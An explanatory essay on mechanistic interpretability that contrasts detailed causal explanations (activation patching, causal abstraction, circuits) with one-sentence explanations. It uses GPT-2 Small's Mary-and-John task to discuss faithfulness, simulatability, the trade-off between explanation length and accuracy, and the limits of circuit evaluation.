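# Detailed causal explanations and simple natural-language explanations of neural network outputs

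## The two kinds of explanation

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". One way to explain that output is to intervene on the network's internal parts, one after another, and record how each intervention affects the answer. This produces a dense causal explanation, a long list of measured effects that can be accurate but too large for anyone to use. Another way is to write a natural-language explanation, such as "the model picks the name that has appeared only once", which is quick to read but may misdescribe what the network does.

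The Mary and John prompt is a standard test case for research on how networks compute. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated 100,000 prompts of this form, varying the names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small scored the recipient above the giver on 99.3% of them.

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; this prompt has 14, counting the comma. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, the model computes a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library, prints these scores for a nearly identical prompt in which John gives away a bottle of milk. "Mary" gets 18.09, "the" gets 15.38 and "John" gets 15.35. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's, which is 2.74 here. Because probability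 grows exponentially with the logit, this difference makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John".

The model has 12 layers between the tokens and the logits. At each token position it keeps a list of 768 numbers, and each layer adds to these numbers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Somewhere in the 144 heads, the model has to identify John as the person who already has a role in the sentence.

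### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find out which heads matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher saves the activations. The corrupted run uses a prompt that differs in one important respect, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference turns negative. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one chosen head's output with its saved output from the clean run. The later parts of the network then recompute using the replaced output, which produces a new logit difference.

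The score for the head is the share of the original behaviour that the swap brings back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. In an invented example, the clean run gives Mary a logit of 18 and John 15, a difference of +3. The corrupted run gives Mary 14 and John 16, a difference of −2. With one head patched, Mary gets 14.5 and John 15.5, a difference of −1. Recovery is then (−1 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.2. The model would still answer "John", but patching this one head restores a fifth of the difference between the two runs. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Scores can also be negative. A patch that moved the difference to −2.5 would score −0.1. In the TransformerLens tutorial, which averages over eight prompts, the real clean and corrupted values are +3.55 and −3.55. Recent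 papers on quite different behaviour, such as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), report the same ratio as a percentage.

A high recovery score does not mean that the patched head produced the behaviour alone, because the head's output reflects everything upstream of it in the clean run. The direction of the swap also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that putting clean activations into a corrupted run shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run shows what is necessary to maintain it. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", patching clean activations into one of them restores "Mary", but corrupting one does no harm because the other is still enough to produce it. A researcher who only corrupted each head in turn would conclude that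 neither matters.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which parts of the network patching identifies. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching identified only one of the three heads that write the recipient's name to the output. When they replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, it identified all three. Patching depends on the difference between two particular prompts, so it misses parts of the network that respond the same way to both.

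Ablation is a less precise relative of this method. The researcher removes a component's contribution, setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and observes how the output changes. But an activation at the second "John" may hold many facts at once, such as that the text is English, that this word is a name, and that the name has come up before. Zeroing the activation removes all of them, whereas a patch from a well-chosen second prompt changes only what depends on who does the giving. Wang and colleagues found zeroing noisy in practice, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's usual value, and they used averages instead.

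Both methods change something and measure the consequence, whereas attention weights are read off a single run without changing anything. An attention weight is a number showing how strongly a head draws on an earlier position. According to TransformerLens, a heavy weight on "Mary" shows only that information moved from that position, and by the later layers a position may hold information that has little to do with its own word. The weight therefore doesn't establish that "Mary" was the reason for the answer. For a time, many researchers regarded attention as inherently interpretable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites this as a claim that people accepted before anyone had verified it, and that later work put in doubt.

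### A table and a sentence

The model's output "Mary" can be explained in two ways, which are useful for different purposes. The first is a table of 144 recovery scores, produced by running the patching procedure on every head. Most of the scores are close to zero, around ten stand out, and a few of those are negative. The second is the sentence "the model picks the name that has appeared only once".

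The simple explanation, that the model picks the name that appears only once, is much easier to use for prediction. If we change the names to Anna and Paul and have Paul do the giving, a reader will predict "Anna" and almost always be right. But "the model picks the person who is not doing the giving" is just as plausible and makes the same predictions on ordinary prompts. To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, so that both names appeared twice. The only-once explanation then makes no prediction, while the not-the-giver explanation still predicts "Mary". The share of prompts on which the model ranked John above Mary rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was only 0.4%. The effect of repeating Mary's name contradicts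 the not-the-giver explanation, but the only-once explanation gives no reason to expect that the model would still favour Mary about three times in four.

A reader with only the table could not have made a prediction here. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold for the prompts that produced them, and none of those prompts had a second Mary. Still, Wang and colleagues thought of repeating Mary because their causal interventions had shown the model relying on duplicate detection, though they concede that someone could have thought of the test without them.

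The table is easier to check. Every entry comes from an experiment that anyone with the model can rerun. To check a sentence, a reader has to work out what it implies and then test that, and a sentence can pass many such tests while getting the mechanism wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a fluent and mostly sound account of this task by GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote that a group of middle-layer heads pushes down the logit of the giver's name. Wang and colleagues found instead that those heads turn the attention of later heads away from John, and the later heads then copy "Mary" to the output. Both mechanisms favour "Mary" over "John", so a reader could not tell from the output alone which account is right.

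The difference matters to an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour. The table suggests places to intervene, while the only-once sentence suggests only rewording the prompt. But the effects in the table can't simply be added together. Wang and colleagues found that removing almost any single MLP did little damage to performance on the task, while removing all the MLPs after the first layer destroyed it. A table of one-at-a-time effects would not show this. A more precise table would also be much larger, since scoring each head separately at each of the 14 positions gives 2,016 entries for this one short prompt.

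The two kinds can overlap, since a sentence can report the result of an intervention. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to state in words whether a given patch would change an output, and what the new output would be. Natural-language explanations are risky because their form doesn't show whether they are based on any such measurement.

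### Faithfulness, plausibility, simplicity and simulatability

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot tell how faithful an explanation is by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. To show why the distinction matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation is an approximation and will differ from the model somewhere.

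Faithfulness and plausibility can still be correlated. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching to score the faithfulness of models' written explanations, had GPT-4o rate the same explanations for plausibility, and found a positive correlation on two datasets. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. A correlation across models is also of little help in judging a particular explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as persuasiveness whether or not the explanation is faithful, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

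Simplicity has no agreed unit. A natural measure for a causal explanation is the number of components it cites, and for a sentence it is the number of words, or perhaps of separate ideas. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest considering size and recovered performance together. They find recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulatability as the degree to which an explanation helps a reader predict the model's outputs on unseen inputs. A stricter version, from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), is based on what a reader would infer from the explanation about altered inputs. It measures separately how many of these inputs the reader can make a prediction for and how often those predictions are right. The only-once sentence fails on the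 first measure for the prompt with two Marys, because it gives the reader no basis for a prediction.

Some work, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human or AI reader predicts the model's behavior. But a reader can predict well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Any English speaker would finish the Mary and John prompt correctly without help, and Poché and colleagues found that AI readers can score well by solving the task themselves. A simulatability score therefore means little unless researchers subtract the same reader's score without the explanation. The informative inputs are those on which the model does something a sensible person would not expect.

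GPT-2 Small does that when the object is a set of keys. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested it on 300 prompts of the Mary and John type, with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active on 42 of the 61 failed prompts and 3 of the 239 successful ones. A natural explanation is that the model mistakes the keys for encryption keys, and that this confusion disrupts its handling of the names.

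That explanation is plausible but, as far as the evidence goes, unfaithful. Moghadasi and Ghaderi deleted the feature's contribution and ran the 45 prompts again. If the explanation were right, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. When they repeated the analysis with five random samples of prompts, the failure on "the keys" appeared in every sample, at 75% or more, but the cryptographic feature ranked first in only one. The cause may lie in an earlier layer or in several features acting together, and the experiment does not show which. It does rule out the simple explanation, which was based on a correlation and a suggestive label.

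An explanation can also be faithful but too detailed for a human to use. A printout of GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters, with instructions for the arithmetic, would be perfectly faithful because it would reproduce every output, including the failures on keys. But no human could predict anything from it in a lifetime. The table of 144 scores has a much milder form of the same problem. The TransformerLens tutorial calls one of its own heatmaps of head effects "initially hard to interpret", and the pattern became clear only in a second plot of those effects against another set of measurements.

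### Target and foil

The question "Why did the model output 'Mary'?" is indefinite because it leaves out the alternative to "Mary". The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that explanations usually answer a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The output to be explained is the target (Lipton's word was "fact"), and the alternative is the foil. A good answer cites a cause of the target that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. In a well-known medical example, Jones has paresis, a late complication of syphilis that most people with syphilis never develop. Syphilis is therefore a poor explanation of why Jones has paresis at all, but a good explanation of why Jones has it rather than Smith, if Smith never had syphilis.

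GPT-2 Small's scores show how much an explanation depends on the foil. In the TransformerLens example, "the" and "John" are nearly tied for second place, at 15.38 and 15.35. Explaining why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" involves which name the sentence repeats, but repetition may have little to do with why it prefers "Mary" to "the", which is a question about why a name should come next at all. A head that raised the logits of all names equally would help explain why "Mary" beat "the" but not why it beat "John", since the difference between the two names' logits would stay the same. The puzzle of the keys has the same ambiguity. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so their failure rate does not show whether "Mary" lost to "John" or to something like "the". For the same reason, their overall accuracy of 79.7% is hard to compare with the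 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, which concerns only the two names.

Naming a foil is a legitimate way to shorten an explanation, because whatever the target and the foil have in common can be left out without losing accuracy. Other cuts do lose some accuracy, and whether the loss matters depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. For someone who only wants to know which of two names GPT-2 Small will favour in an ordinary sentence, the only-once rule is right more than 99% of the time, and it doesn't matter that the rule leaves out 144 heads. But someone who relied on the cryptography story to repair the failure on "the keys" would delete a feature, and the model would then get two prompts right out of 45 instead of three.

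## What theory says about length and accuracy

A full trace of the arithmetic that a network performs on an input is a perfectly accurate explanation of its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this the "straightforward explanation" in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of networks through the causal workings of their internal parts.) Such a trace is always available, but it can be too long to be useful. GPT-2 Small performs more than a billion multiplications on the 14 tokens of the Mary and John prompt. Listed in order, these multiplications amount to a formal proof that the model outputs "Mary", but reading them would not help anyone understand the output.

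To identify what is wrong with the trace, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, score it against a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They drew up the list because two research teams had published apparently valid explanations of how the same model performs the same task, but the mechanisms they described were incompatible.

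The list draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesian accounts supply accuracy, the probability P(data | E) that an explanation E gives to the observations. Thomas Kuhn's account supplies consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is the same probability computed for observations that nobody had when they wrote the explanation. Carl Hempel's supplies the appeal to general laws. From David Deutsch comes the requirement that an explanation be hard to vary, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi express as a formula. No small edit to the explanation should increase

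log P(data | E) − complexity(E)

so each added detail has to improve the fit by more than it adds in complexity. The trace does well on accuracy, consistency and causal detail. But it compresses nothing, predicts nothing about any other prompt and appeals to no law. It is also easy to vary, since a small change to a single weight will typically leave the model's performance as it was. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, and the trace has none of them.

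Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in the explanation, its description length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually count how many features are active at once, and a larger dictionary of features can keep that number low. But a larger dictionary also increases the bits needed to identify each active feature, from about 10 for a dictionary of a thousand features to about 20 for a million. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, switching from this count to description length gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

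### The trade-off curve

Let L(e) be the length of the shortest explanation whose error is at most e. The 300 prompts on which Moghadasi and Ghaderi found the failures with "the keys" provide a small example. Suppose an explanation only has to predict whether GPT-2 Small will produce the right name, and its error is the share of prompts it gets wrong.

| Explanation | Length | Wrong predictions |
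|---|---|---|
| "It always succeeds" | 3 words | 61 of 300 (20.3%) |
| "It succeeds unless the object is the keys" | 8 words | 22 of 300 (7.3%) |
| The same, plus a list of the 22 exceptions | about 300 words | none |

The first five extra words remove 39 errors, but removing the remaining 22 takes almost 300 more. Each row gives an upper bound on L, because someone may find a shorter wording that does equally well.

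As e grows, L(e) can only fall or stay level, since an explanation accurate enough for a strict limit is also accurate enough for a lenient one. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves this in general terms. Rao treats an explanation as a function that imitates the model, and measures its length by Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. Rao also proves that an explanation with no error on any input must be as long as the shortest program for the model itself. This is nearly true by definition, because such an explanation computes the same function as the model. The theorem does not establish how often a shorter explanation is wrong, and it could be wrong on only one input in a trillion. There is also no general way to compute the Kolmogorov complexity of a real network.

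How steeply the curve falls is an empirical question. At one extreme is a network whose answers to a million yes-or-no questions are as random as coin flips. Information theory gives the minimum length of an explanation in this case as about a million bits for no error, 920,000 for 1% error, 530,000 for 10% and 190,000 for 25%. At the other extreme is a network that reports whether a number is even, which one short sentence can explain without error. Trained networks presumably fall somewhere in between, and their position may vary from one behaviour to another.

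Rao also shows how to explain any smooth function by dividing the input space into small cells and stating one value for each. With ten steps per input, a function of three inputs needs 1,000 cells and a function of ten inputs needs 10 billion. Rao cites this growth as a reason networks with many inputs are so hard to explain. But the calculation gives only an upper bound on L. For example, "it adds its inputs" completely explains a network that adds a hundred numbers.

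A method may not find the shortest explanation at its level of accuracy. In the example above, a 100-word explanation with an error of 20% would be far off the curve, and its author could make it both shorter and more accurate. A new method can therefore beat an old one on both length and accuracy without contradicting the trade-off, because the old method was not on the curve.

More seriously, a curve based on outputs doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the cause. The explanation "it fails when the cryptographic keys feature is active" makes 22 wrong predictions, as many as the rule about the keys, although deleting that feature did not repair the failures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness, in their terms, also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations, layer by layer.

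### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test those intermediate steps. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies a version of it to language. In this version, the researcher writes the explanation as an algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a location in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a location always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable.

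One example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. A researcher can test this with activation patching, by running the network on (4, 5, 6), saving the activation at that location, and inserting it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the location holds x + y, the output of the second run should change from 6 to exactly 4 + 5 + 3, or 12.

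One such swap proves little, and this particular one cannot separate the hypothesis from its closest rivals. A location that held y + z would also produce 12, as 1 + 5 + 6. Taking the activation from a run on (7, 3, 5) instead does separate them:

| Sum held at the location | Expected output, swap from (4, 5, 6) | Expected output, swap from (7, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 9 |
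| x + z | 12 | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the two outputs match on 870 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 0.87.

The test can give a negative result. Geiger and colleagues looked for the structure of a logical algorithm in two networks that judge how one sentence relates to another. They found part of that structure in the network that scored 88% on a hard benchmark, and none in the one that scored 46%.

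Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition experiment on a real model. They trained GPT-2 Small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, then tested each hypothesis at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, the model held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it held only the total. Between those layers, no partial sum matched well, though x + y matched better than the other two pairs. They suggest this is because the model reads from left to right and can see x, but not z, when it processes y.

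The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, including early ones where no addition had happened yet. It specifies no intermediate step that could be wrong, and transferring everything in a layer that affects the answer also transfers the answer. High accuracy therefore means little unless the hypothesis also makes a specific claim about how the network computes the answer.

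Pîslar and colleagues measure an explanation's content by its coverage, the number of inputs for which it proposes some internal structure. Their combined models apply one algorithm to some inputs, another to others, and none to the rest. In an invented example, "x + y first" has an accuracy of 0.7 over all inputs but 0.95 over the half that it fits best, so a researcher could claim either all the inputs at 0.7 or half of them at 0.95. Adding "y + z first" for some of the remaining inputs might extend coverage to 70% at the same 0.95, but it would make the explanation longer. On the addition task and a Boolean logic task, the combined models covered more inputs than single algorithms did at every level of accuracy.

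### When the mapping does the work

A researcher who assigns a variable to a location must decide what counts as a location. It could be a group of neurons or, as in the work of Pîslar and colleagues, a set of directions in activation space, which a linear function can pick out. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers are allowed to transform the activations first with any reversible function, however complicated.

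They proved that, in that case, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as strings of text do.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
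- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If no information is lost, every input produces a different activation, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and pass on an activation that leads to the required answer. The match is then perfect, but the mapping is doing the computation instead of the network.

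Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings and tested them on new examples, because a proof that such a function exists does not show that anyone could find it. One experiment used the Mary and John task and an algorithm with a single inner variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order in both clauses. The algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even on language models with random weights. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they cannot perform the task. With linear mappings, however, the accuracy approached 100% only in the fully trained model, and it rose as the model got better at the task.

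Another experiment casts doubt on claims about where a network computes something. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear mappings found the intermediate results in the early layers but mostly failed to find them in the third. Non-linear mappings found them almost perfectly in all three. For one algorithm, however, every kind of mapping stayed at about 50% accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a mapping that was too small.

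Restricting researchers to linear mappings avoids the problem, but there is good evidence that networks encode some information in non-linear ways, which linear mappings would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Still, it seems clear that when we weigh length against accuracy, the length of an explanation should include the mapping that connects it to the network. If a two-line algorithm needs another eight-layer network to connect it to the model, that network counts towards the explanation's length.

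### Compact proofs

In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed judging explanations by the proofs they make possible. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method, a researcher turns an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a minimum close to the true accuracy and needs little computation to verify.

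The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This proof gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works, and it corresponds to the trace. It takes 1,000 runs when the input is three whole numbers from 1 to 10, which is easy, but would take about 10⁶⁶ runs for 14-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000.

Understanding the mechanism can shorten the proof. Suppose the adding network first computes x + y, and its later layers use only that sum and z. The researcher can check the first step on the 100 pairs of x and y, which have only 19 different sums, and then check the second step on each sum with each of the 10 values of z. This takes 290 checks instead of 1,000. If the explanation were wrong, the shortcut would fail, because pairs with the same sum would lead to different answers.

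In a real network, the activations for 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 will probably differ a little, and the short proof has to assume that this difference does the most harm possible. It might therefore guarantee only 90% accuracy for a network that is always right. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tend to give looser guarantees, but that more faithful explanations of the mechanism gave both tighter guarantees and more efficient proofs.

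This method measures the computation needed to check a proof, and a proof that a computer checks quickly may still be unreadable to a human. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models, where many small irregularities would each weaken the bound.

### The difficulty of finding small circuits

A short explanation may exist but be too hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that accounts for a behaviour. They used multilayer perceptrons, the simple networks that also form the MLP layers of a language model, and treated each neuron as a separate part. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed.

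Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run. Finding a circuit below a given size is harder, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Requiring the circuit to match the network on all inputs makes the problem harder still, because even checking a candidate may be infeasible. Finding a small set of neurons to patch is also NP-complete.

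The obvious ways around these results mostly fail. Keeping the network shallow does not make the search tractable in general. Accepting a circuit that is close to the smallest does not help either, under any of the five definitions of "close" examined.

A more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is feasible. Such a circuit is sufficient and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. One method is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the last neuron removed is essential to it, but many of its other neurons may do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which discard components one at a time when removing them has little effect, are suited to finding such circuits. That would help explain why these methods sometimes give useful results but often return circuits that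 are too large or that fail on new inputs.

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and correct for every possible network, if the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold. But training may produce networks that are unusually easy to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, although they think the experimental evidence so far counts against it. Some NP-complete problems are also manageable in practice, and the search for a small circuit on a single input can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good software exists. The results concern only the search, so they do not show that small circuits are rare or that a researcher with a good hypothesis would have trouble testing it on particular inputs.

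### The argument from incompressibility

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, makes a broader case against short mechanistic explanations. Its argument has four premises:

1. A model's weights contain its abilities, and the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes.
2. A human can hold in mind an explanation of about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte.
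3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a vastly smaller model could do the same job, and nobody would have needed the large one.
4. A summary of the main patterns omits the edge cases, and edge cases are often where the risks arise.

According to the commentary, an account of a model's mechanisms is unlikely to be both detailed enough to be useful and short enough to understand.

The first premise is true, but a model's file size measures only the space its weights take up, which may be far more than its behaviour requires. The GPT-2 Small that Pîslar and colleagues trained to add takes up about half a gigabyte, but the five words "it adds the three numbers" describe what it does on all 1,000 inputs. The third premise is still plausible for a general-purpose model. The commentary quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in 2018 that if simple rules could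 identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

A single behaviour may still compress well even if the whole model does not, because L(e) depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover. Similarly, many encyclopedia articles can be summarised in a paragraph that preserves their contents, though the whole encyclopedia cannot. Rao concludes that explanations of a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model and still be accurate within that region. The ten-word only-once rule for the Mary and John prompts is one example.

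That reply does not answer the point about edge cases. Rao distinguishes expected error, the average over the inputs that people use, from worst-case error, the largest error on any input. The only-once rule has a small expected error, but its worst-case error is as large as possible because it names the wrong person on some prompts. This is acceptable to someone who wants to know what a model usually does, but not to someone who has to rule out a rare and dangerous output. Dividing the model into separate behaviours helps the second person only if that output falls within one of the behaviours explained. The argument from incompressibility is therefore much stronger against using short explanations as safety guarantees than against using them to describe ordinary behaviour.

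The second premise is the weakest. With diagrams, notes and time, people understand many things that take more than a paragraph to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite of the premise, that humans could understand most of the important behaviour of such systems if they had good explanations and aids to memory. They offer no argument for this, and they acknowledge that models may rely on "alien concepts" which no explanation could convey to a human. They also think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if the conjecture is false.

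The AI Frontiers commentary accepts some concise descriptions. It recommends studying patterns across many neurons at once, much as meteorologists study weather systems without following every molecule. That approach also works only if much of the detail can be left out.

### Details that make no difference

Some philosophers of causation argue that leaving out detail can make an explanation better, not just easier to read. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. "Because the triangle was red" has the right level of detail for explaining the peck, a property philosophers call proportionality. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "because it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue one.

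On James Woodward's account, a good explanation identifies which interventions would have changed the outcome, without suggesting that others would have changed it too. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens describes a way to reach such an explanation. He starts with a full causal account and removes every detail he can while the rest still guarantees the event, so that only the details that made a difference remain.

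By this standard, the trace of the Mary and John prompt is a worse explanation than the sentence about repeated names, even for a reader with unlimited patience. The trace includes the effects of the store and the drink but does not show that other places and most other objects would also have led to "Mary". Removing such details does not make an explanation less accurate, so it brings the explanation closer to the curve L(e).

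Which details make a difference depends on the question and on how exact the answer has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." For most of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts, an explanation can leave out the object being given, but it has to mention the object when it is "the keys".

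## What short circuits leave out

A circuit is less detailed than the full trace but more detailed than the one-sentence rule, because it keeps only the parts of the network that account for a behaviour. The best-known example is the circuit Wang and colleagues published in 2022 for the Mary and John task. The model is small and now very old, but other researchers have tested the circuit so often that we know a good deal about what it leaves out.

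### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it can't distinguish a head that writes "Mary" to the output from one that only influences another head that does. They therefore used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the logits. After finding the heads that affect the logits directly, they looked for the heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the names in the prompt.

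They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads (three classes) | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |

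Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that is left. This is the only-once rule, with each step located in the network. The circuit contains about 1% of all pairs of head and token position, if each head is counted only at the positions where it carries out its step.

Separate experiments support each role in the table. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write to the output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

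Even the 26-head account loses something when we shorten it to a sentence. The heads do pass on the name "John", as "Turn attention away from John" suggests, but they also pass on the position where the name first appeared, which matters more. Altering the position signal from the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So the model seems mostly to avoid a position in the sentence, whichever name is there.

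The circuit also depends on parts of the model that it doesn't describe. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all their main experiments, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### Backup heads and the three tests

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying "Mary". The eight with the largest direct effect after the removal are the backup name movers. In the intact model, four of them already behaved much like name movers, but others did something different, such as copying both names equally. The researchers suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

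Because of backup heads, a short list of heads can be sufficient for an output but not necessary. A circuit with the three name movers and no backups can produce "Mary" by itself. Yet removing those name movers from the full model barely affects its performance, while someone who read only the short list would expect the model to fail.

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways. One was faithfulness, which they measured by comparing the average logit difference of the circuit alone with that of the whole model. The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour.

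A complete circuit must still behave like the model when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit without backups fails this test, because removing the name movers ruins the circuit and barely affects the model. The full circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the researchers also ran a search that built up a set of heads to remove, adding one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. It found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart in logit difference, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually saw no pattern in them.

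The last test, minimality, requires every head to make a substantial difference in at least one situation, such as when its backups are missing. All the heads passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads and had about half as many heads as the full circuit. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, possibly because leaving out the negative heads made up for other omissions. Faithfulness and length alone would favor the simpler circuit, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was far less complete.

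Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee a good circuit either. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván describe a toy network in which a node A performs the task perfectly and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. A alone passes every test, but so does the circuit of all three nodes, because removing only one of the two canceling nodes spoils the output. The minimality test checks whether each node matters individually, so it doesn't detect that the pair could be removed together without loss.

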